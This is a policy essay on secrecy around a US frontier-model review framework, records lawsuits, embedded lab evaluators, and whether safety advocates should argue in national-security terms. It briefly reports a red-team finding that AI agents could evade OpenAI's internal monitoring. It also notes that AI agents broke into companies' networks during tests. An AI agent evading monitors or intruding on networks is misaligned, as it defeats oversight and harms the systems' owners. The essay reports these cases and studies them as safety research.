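The Pentagon has also removed previously public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts, including $142 million for Project Maven. According to Poulson's *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, a defence official justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules.

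Seeming to help a rival can hurt advocates politically even when no rule forbids it. Anyone who asks for a delay can expect the reply that China will not wait, and critics adapt to this. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, describes a letter from five Democratic senators complaining about the administration's erratic treatment of new models. One of their main arguments was that unpredictable rules would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's CSET told Gioino that customers choose those models mainly because they are cheap and easy to adapt, though he agreed that unpredictability makes matters worse. The senators may have chosen the argument because the White House cares about China. There is no way to count how many advocates have said nothing for fear of the same reply.

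### The meetings of August 2026

On 4 August 2026 White House staff presented the finished framework for reviewing new models to AI companies. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" as attending, and Nolan adds Google. Nolan's source and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describe a handful of firms, but 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports more than ten. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to "meetings" in the plural, so a handful of companies may have attended one session and the rest another.

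Besides being briefed, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft in late July and sent in edits, according to a Politico story that Gioino cites. The public does not know which edits officials accepted.

These accounts all describe a meeting with industry. None names a safety group among those present or reports that one asked to attend and was refused. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules on advanced AI, protested afterwards, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that outsiders could not judge the quality of the government's tests or see which organizations were shaping the framework.

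Smaller labs that officials had not invited also still lacked information, Axios reported. Semafor found concern in the industry that these firms would stay out of a voluntary programme because they knew too little about it. Allies lacked information too, and nobody outside could say whether a foreign government might count as a "trusted partner" with early access to models. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June.

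Officials explained very little. The day before the meeting, one told Axios that the government was not going to share things with everyone just because they were unclassified. The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. At the meeting, officials reportedly promised a public event later that month to promote the framework, but still did not intend to publish it.

### Suing for records

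The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, without a clearance or an invitation. If the agency refuses or misses its deadline, the requester can sue, and a judge can order the agency to release any records the law's exemptions do not cover. The agency usually has to produce an index that describes each record it is withholding and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

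The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped The Intercept bring the lawsuit that led to the release of the Pentagon's contracts with AI labs. The government cited military secrecy and corporate confidentiality for some of its redactions. Requesters also depend on the agency to send the right document, and there was a dispute over whether The Intercept had received a draft instead of a final contract.

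Protect Democracy has had less success with the review framework. It sued on 1 September, less than a month after requesting the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In its *Complaint* (2026), it names four federal bodies and asks for "expedited disclosure of the rules". Two weeks later, the White House science office released 132 pages. Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*) found almost nothing legible in them except the names of two officials.

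The nonprofit then narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the trusted partners, and the terms on which companies join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government did this despite an agreement reached in September.

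Even so, the index showed that 28 of the records are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners officials had cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to its first 20 or so partners, and the latest is dated 17 September. The messages fit better with reports that the government approved individual customers than with a White House official's insistence that companies alone decide the scope of a release. They also suggest that the government kept approving customers after the summer's improvised arrangements had ended.

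The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for classified information, although the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that it was unclassified. The framework may contain classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it by early November.

Other groups have used the same law to ask about security agencies' own use of AI. The ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024) sought the NSA's records on how its AI affects Americans' civil liberties. Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) announces a suit on behalf of a nonprofit news organization for records of senior military officials' use of generative AI.

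### Suing the companies and changing the law

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

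Because the plaintiffs sued companies, they don't have to overcome the deference that the D.C. Circuit showed the Pentagon in Anthropic's case. If the suit survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. But a judge might order them to keep those documents confidential, and the federal government can intervene in a private case to protect state secrets. The halt the plaintiffs want would be an extraordinary use of a law that usually deals with matters like deceptive selling.

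Officials find questions from members of Congress harder to ignore, but a letter from the minority party does not oblige them to answer. The five senators asked what standards the administration uses to judge a model dangerous, which agencies decide, what legal authority they have and how a company can appeal. Outsiders were still asking similar questions in October. A law such as the FRONTIER Act, which would give the work to a civilian agency, could force officials to answer them.

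States cannot classify federal information, and their legislatures do most of their work in public. A California law of September 2025 protects AI company employees who report dangers and requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, which advocates in any state can then read. But the federal government may override such laws. 高 reports that Trump told officials in December 2025 to list burdensome state AI laws, and that they considered using federal funds to pressure states. OpenAI wants a single federal law to replace the state ones, while Anthropic opposes that unless the federal law is at least as strong. State lawmakers also have an interest in what the federal government keeps secret, and Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave a declaration supporting Protect Democracy's suit.

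### Evaluators inside the labs

In the autumn of 2026, two companies gave outside evaluators much better access than any American security agency has publicly offered. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do on their own, have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

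OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay matters most just before a launch, when a bad finding could still affect the release.

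An earlier project suggests that this kind of access can change what a company does. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes several ways an agent could avoid detection. It also reports that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). OpenAI may have planned this change anyway, but few advocates can point to such a concrete result.

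METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Government review could also narrow what evaluators see. Under the framework, a lab's employees would reportedly have limited access to a model during the 30-day review, and evaluators who are treated like employees would presumably face the same limits. Nothing public suggests that evaluators keep access to a model once it is on the Pentagon's classified networks.

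| Route | What advocates can gain | Does it need a company's consent? | Who else can close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records lawsuits | Documents they may publish | No, but companies' trade secrets stay hidden | Agencies that cite exemptions, if judges agree |
| The nonprofits' suit | Internal documents; possibly a court order | No | Judges |
| Congress | Answers from officials; new law | No | The majority party or the president |
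| State law | Published safety plans; protection for whistleblowers | No | Congress, by overriding the states |
| Embedded evaluators | Information, presence, publication and some influence | Yes | Government, by restricting access to a model |
| Government posts | Secret information and a seat at meetings | Partly, since labs submit models voluntarily | Whoever runs the agency |

### Safety researchers in government

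Some AI safety researchers took government posts. In 2024 Paul Christiano, who had founded a nonprofit for alignment research, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, joined the UK AI Safety Institute as research director.

In a memorandum later that year, Biden told the American institute to test for malicious autonomous behaviour, and the British institute later expanded its work on loss of control. This is the best available evidence that safety researchers have achieved something inside security bodies, but the institutes might have done the same without them. The American gains also proved fragile when Trump's officials rewrote the institute's brief and paused its public reports.

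Advocates who stayed outside government and took up security arguments have had less visible influence so far. Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety helped write the strategy of deterring a bid for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, but there is no public evidence that any government has adopted it. The Future of Life Institute supported a survey in which national security professionals said they worried about AI catastrophe. Campaigners can cite it, but no official has publicly changed a rule because of it.

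### Other explanations for lost access

The change of administration partly explains who was invited. In February 2024 Biden's Commerce Department set up a consortium of more than 200 organizations, including civil society groups, to work with the AI Safety Institute. The Trump White House mostly consulted companies and their trade groups about its framework. But much of the secrecy predates the change. The ACLU had to sue the NSA in April 2024, and the Pentagon deleted the Maven records before Trump returned to office. In 2017, long before there were frontier models to buy, Congress told the defense secretary to establish a preference for other transactions in prototype work, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

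Industry lobbying for secrecy is plausible because three labs edited the framework. The government also gives the companies' confidential customer lists as a reason for hiding the names of trusted partners, and a large lab might well prefer rules that its smaller rivals cannot read. But labs have asked for something different in public. OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI about a week before news broke that officials had stopped its reports, and Anthropic wants mandatory tests and independent evaluation.

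Partisan hostility to safety groups could also keep them out. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left", and many people associate the company with the safety movement. Yet Anthropic was editing the framework five months after he banned it from government. It had models that officials needed to test, which no nonprofit can offer. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, complained about the closed-door process as strongly as the safety groups did.

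The most useful comparisons hold some of these causes constant. In January 2026, CAISI invited anyone to comment on how to secure AI agents. By August, the White House was discussing its framework only with companies. The same president was in office throughout, and his party's general attitude to safety groups had not changed, but Anthropic had announced Mythos in April and Trump had given the NSA a central role in June. This favours securitization as an explanation, although a request for written comments is a much smaller concession than a seat at a meeting. A fairer test would be whether the White House invited nonprofits to meetings on subjects such as children's use of chatbots that summer. If it did, general hostility towards outsiders would not explain their absence from the meetings on frontier models.

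Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to publish findings about dangerous models, so a security framing does not have to end publication. Something about American agencies or politics must also matter. If a future Democratic president kept the framework secret, Trump's dislike of safety groups could not be the reason.

Internal records would be stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Emails about the August invitations might show that officials worried a wider audience would help attackers, that labs asked for privacy, or that someone removed a group because of its politics. One clue is already in the October index, where the government identifies a draft executive order dated 24 May as the record covering the legal authority for the review. The government withheld this draft under the exemption for internal deliberation and legal advice, and did not claim that releasing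 it would harm national security.

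## Should safety advocates argue in national-security terms?

People who want governments to prevent an AI catastrophe have to choose how to describe the risk. If a model could help someone design a new disease, they could present it as a weapon for a hostile state, a danger to everyone alive, or a hazardous commercial product that a regulator should test, like a drug. Each description implies that different officials should respond, and with different remedies. Advocates disagree most about whether to use national-security terms.

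### What security agencies can offer

Security agencies have money and staff that advocates lack. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spends billions of dollars a year countering threats from weapons of mass destruction, and its analysts are used to planning for disasters that have never happened. A lab can encrypt its weights, but only a government can arrest a spy or order the lab's competitors to stop training.

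A military might pay for safety research that ordinary customers won't. People who use a chatbot to write emails have little reason to pay more for proof that it always shuts down on command, but a general who puts AI in charge of a drone fleet has a very good reason to. The Pentagon could make such research a condition of its contracts.

National-security arguments appeal to safety advocates politically because they can give them access to governments that dislike regulation. The policy writer Anton Leicht explains in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that Republicans have little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might want to make a strategic capability safer and more reliable.

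Advocates can sincerely argue in national-security terms, since an AI that killed everyone would also kill every American. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) writes about nuclear weapons that national security and humanity's survival are often intertwined, and that neglecting humanity's survival defeats the main purpose of national security.

### What advocates cannot control

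Safety advocates may convince officials that AI is a matter of survival, but the officials decide whom to fear. An advocate may testify that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, and a senator may conclude that the United States must build one before China does. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, equating AI leadership with national security creates "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation".

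Leicht expects securitization to weaken outside experts' influence, because officials can reply that the experts have not seen the secret capabilities. He also expects it to encourage military racing, make access to AI less equal between countries, and damage the competition that put American labs ahead. He thinks it is irreversible because companies will protect their defence contracts and agencies will protect their new budgets.

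History does not fully support the claim that securitization is irreversible. The American government treated strong encryption as a munition until the 1990s, then gave up most of its export controls after companies and academics fought them for years. But encryption was easy to copy, and online shops needed it. A closed programme to build frontier models might have fewer outside users demanding that the models be released.

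Switching to national-security terms may not fool anyone for long either. A passage quoted in the comments on Leicht's site imagines a "head of AI security" who asks Congress to limit open models and warns about loss of control. Legislators would soon notice his resemblance to the old "head of AI safety". Another quoted passage describes the debate on the 1963 nuclear test ban, in which supporters relied on scientific expertise and then met opponents with equal credentials. Safety advocates could face the same problem, since security agencies will have their own experts.

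Some concerns fit a national-security framing badly, however advocates word them. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), ranks harm to democracy among the most important risks of AI and thinks it gets too little attention. A security agency is poorly placed to guard against this harm because it might misuse AI itself.

### Sears's ten cases

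Nathan Sears, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, studied why states often fail to act against dangers to all humanity. He had just completed his dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, when he died in March 2023. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his summary of the dissertation.

Sears looked for cases in which someone "with a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy" had presented an issue as an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action to survive it. He counted an attempt as a failure if it did not produce a response by states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger", so even an attempt that led to a treaty failed if the treaty left the danger in place.

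| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Success, at least in part | Spread of nuclear weapons; biological weapons; nuclear winter (the theory that smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests worldwide); the ozone hole |
| Failure | International control of atomic energy; prohibition of nuclear weapons; global warming; the "climate emergency"; biodiversity loss; AI |

Sears examined three of the ten in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He found that the outcome depended mainly on whether the great powers agreed. In each case, people who described a threat to everyone competed with people who described a threat to the nation. Efforts failed when the second group prevailed and, in his words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

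He proposed that three things influence which account prevails: the stability of the balance of power, the strength and interests of the people at home trying to persuade the government, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. Advocates can do almost nothing about the balance of power, but they can join the domestic argument and try to change leaders' minds.

### The Baruch Plan

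On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, inspect the rest, and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange controls afterwards. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop work on a bomb while the United States still had several. Gromyko's proposal would have made the United States destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved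 the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

The case fits Sears's theory, since both governments worried more about each other than about the bomb. But Baruch's language was thoroughly universal, so appealing to humanity was not enough. The leaders' beliefs also mattered. According to *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded by the arguments for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

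*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), the journal article summarized in the post, builds on Sears's work and describes a pattern that could recur with AI. When physicists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. By the time most people recognized the danger, states had organized their defences around nuclear weapons and found them hard to give up. This is a reason for advocates to make their case early, whatever terms they choose.

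### The Biological Weapons Convention

In 1968 Britain proposed negotiating on biological weapons separately from chemical ones. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, warning that they could cause "global epidemics" and harm future generations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

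Nixon spoke about humanity, but he also had national-security reasons. Biological weapons were hard to control on a battlefield and added little to a nuclear arsenal, while poorer countries might have used them as a cheap substitute for one. The United States could give them up without fearing defeat. In 1946, by contrast, it was asked to give up its most powerful weapon.

The convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, doubts that the case belongs among the successes, since the Soviet programme became the largest ever. The great powers had publicly agreed about the danger, as Sears's theory requires, but one of them was making it worse. A promise not to train superintelligent AI could fail the same way if nobody could check that it was kept.

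### What ten cases can show

Sears's ten cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change, so the same rivalries and industries recur. Sears classified the AI case while it was still unfolding, before the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the American policies that followed. Reclassifying biological weapons as a failure would leave only three successes.

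In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas Sears considered limiting the spread of nuclear weapons at least a partial success. They consider existing explanations of the failures ad hoc and instead examine how people think about time, because calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

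Belfield also asks why Sears left out the control of anti-ballistic missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's missiles, partly because each expected the other to respond to stronger defences by building more warheads. Neither government had to put humanity's security ahead of its own to agree to this. The treaty counts against inferring from Sears that national security always leads to racing, although the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

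Sears's definition of failure also creates a problem. If failure includes an inadequate response to the danger, then showing that national framing leads to "failure" already seems to show that the framing is dangerous. The forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* made roughly this inference, calling national framing "definitionally" dangerous. A commenter objected that a definition can't prove facts about the world. The author admitted the wording was poor and added that states might sometimes act effectively even when macrosecuritization fails.

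This objection does not refute the causal claim, but testing the claim requires evidence of which framing prevailed that is independent of the outcome. A historian who infers that the national-security framing prevailed in 1946 from the two governments' refusal to share control cannot then use that framing to explain the refusal. Speeches and memos from before the decision would be better evidence.

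Governments' interests may also explain both the framing and the result. Governments readily speak for humanity when restraint means giving up little, as with biological weapons or ozone-damaging chemicals that industry could replace, but they speak about the nation when it means giving up a decisive weapon. If that is the main reason for Sears's pattern, advocates would achieve more by making restraint less of a sacrifice, for instance by developing reliable ways to verify an agreement, than by changing their vocabulary.

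Appealing to humanity has dangers of its own. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a few powerful states could present their own interests as those of humanity, and that protection against every possible catastrophe could justify worldwide surveillance. Because of existing hierarchies, a small security elite would probably decide what humanity needs.

### *Against Aschenbrenner* and its critics

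*Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) uses Sears's findings to argue against Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal for a government AI project. It reports that his essay *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of the essay's seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to AI's risk to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China.

The essay's main argument concerns what happens after the United States gains a lead, some of which Aschenbrenner wants to use for safety. To create the project, its supporters would have to persuade the country, including its officials, that national survival depends on supremacy, and then persuade those officials to slow down. Belief in a race would also make rivals reluctant to join a moratorium or a shared international project.

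Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even nuclear deterrence. The essay replies, as Hendrycks and his co-authors later did, that a project to build it would invite attack. That danger could also encourage an agreement, since neither country could be sure of winning. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, negotiators would avoid one problem of 1946, when the United States already had the atomic bomb.

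The essay also suggests that AGI may be so expensive that only a government with emergency powers would pay for it, in which case refusing to securitize AI would delay AGI. This argument is much weaker now that companies have committed sums on the scale of the Manhattan Project without any such government programme.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One accepted that Aschenbrenner had overlooked alternatives but still thought he was more likely right about what to do. Another pointed out that the essay had not addressed a disagreement about how long alignment would take. Aschenbrenner believes that researchers could solve it within months if they had a comfortable lead, so racing looks much less reckless to him than to someone who expects it to take decades.

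The most practical reply came from a commenter who wrote that there was too much opposition to any sensible action, that Trump looked likely to win his party's nomination, and that his running mate, JD Vance, seemed to associate AI safety with "woke" causes. The commenter thought national security officials might be the only people who could change Republican minds, and asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity had much chance.

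The author answered that national framing is often the default but not inevitable, that Republicans care about other things too, and that even if the best strategy is unlikely to work, that does not justify choosing one with a bad record. These points are fair, but they do not show how an appeal to humanity would succeed. The commenter recommended only outreach to security officials, not an AI Manhattan Project, but expected the outreach to lead more or less inevitably to such a project.

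A later post by the same author, *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, is more qualified. It suggests that a government slightly worried about AI might regulate it for ordinary reasons, and that one fully aware of the danger might stop its development. The worst case it describes is in between, where officials understand that superintelligence would bring great power but see China, rather than the AI, as the threat. Telling officials how powerful AI will become can therefore do harm, on this view, if they don't also recognize the danger from the AI itself.

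According to the post, security arguments can favour restraint, as they did with missile defence, but the case for deterring a superintelligence project by sabotage is very fragile. American security officials also resisted the theory of nuclear winter, which suggests they may reject evidence of a danger to everyone when it conflicts with their strategy.

### Rules without an emergency

A third group of proposals avoids the language of survival. Leicht wants governments to handle AI risks through civilian technology policy, debated in public. He thinks free-market Republicans, opponents of foreign wars and safety advocates could form a coalition for this, though they would agree more easily on keeping the military out than on what rules to write.

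*Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that ordinary politics can produce technical standards, tests for dangerous abilities, legal duties on developers and better protection of model weights, without requiring a president to suspend the usual rules.

The European Union's AI Act is the fullest example of ordinary regulation. Guo and Zhang write that the law treats AI systems as capable of infringing fundamental rights, sorts them by risk in advance, and requires a check that products meet the rules (conformity assessment). They count this as securitization, so the Act is ordinary regulation only if securitization is defined more narrowly. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits advocates working inside regulatory bodies with championing the Act's requirements for transparency and adversarial testing, but adds that such insider successes, which also include Biden's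 2023 order, have proved fragile.

Ordinary worries can slow a technology even when no one claims it could cause human extinction. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* cites nuclear power, genetically modified crops in Europe and human gene editing. People afraid of losing their jobs, parents worried about chatbots and advocates worried about catastrophe could support the same restrictions. But a coalition formed around jobs might settle for limits on how employers use AI, leaving labs free to build much more powerful systems and use them internally.

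Ordinary regulation is also slow, and it has trouble with dangers that cross borders or appear suddenly. No consumer agency can keep a foreign intelligence service out of a data centre or negotiate a halt with China. A government needs its security agencies for those tasks, but it can use them under public laws and without putting them in charge of every question about AI. There is a similar dispute over climate policy. In *Climate Change and Global Security*, Martin describes the fear that security framing expands executive power and secrecy, but notes that many agencies already treat climate change as a security issue.

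### The predictions and the events of 2026

| Position | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Argue in national-security terms | A hawkish government will accept as defence what it rejected as safety | Trump created a review of new models, but its label measures only hacking ability |
| Appeal to humanity | Where national framing dominates, rivalry will block restraint | The United States and China agreed on AI talks and human involvement in military decisions, but not on slowing down |
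| Use ordinary regulation | Public rules can reduce serious risks without an emergency | California's 2025 law required published safety plans; Washington relied on an unpublished voluntary framework |

The model review is good evidence that security arguments can persuade a government that dislikes regulation to act. It is weaker evidence that advocates should use them, because officials acted after Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of software flaws, and that frightening demonstration may have influenced them more than anything advocates said. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June confirmed that a state can halt the use of a model within hours, but the government used that power against foreign users and gave no public reasons.

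The talks with China fit Sears's theory in that neither country made a major concession. They also show that national framing does not prevent all cooperation. Supporters of security arguments can point out that measures a state adopts to protect itself sometimes protect others, though none of the measures adopted limited the speed of development.

Ordinary regulation did better in California than at the federal level. This may be because security framing displaces public rules, as its critics predict, or only because Trump opposed regulation from the start.

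*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* also predicts that accidents that might serve as warnings will lead to restraint only if the public sees the AI itself as the danger. If people blame criminals or China, they may conclude that their own side needs more powerful AI. Mythos alarmed officials mostly because of what hackers could do with it. The disclosures that AI agents had broken into real companies' networks during tests were closer to the warning the post describes, since no outside attacker was involved. But the American government has not publicly added tests for such behaviour to its review.
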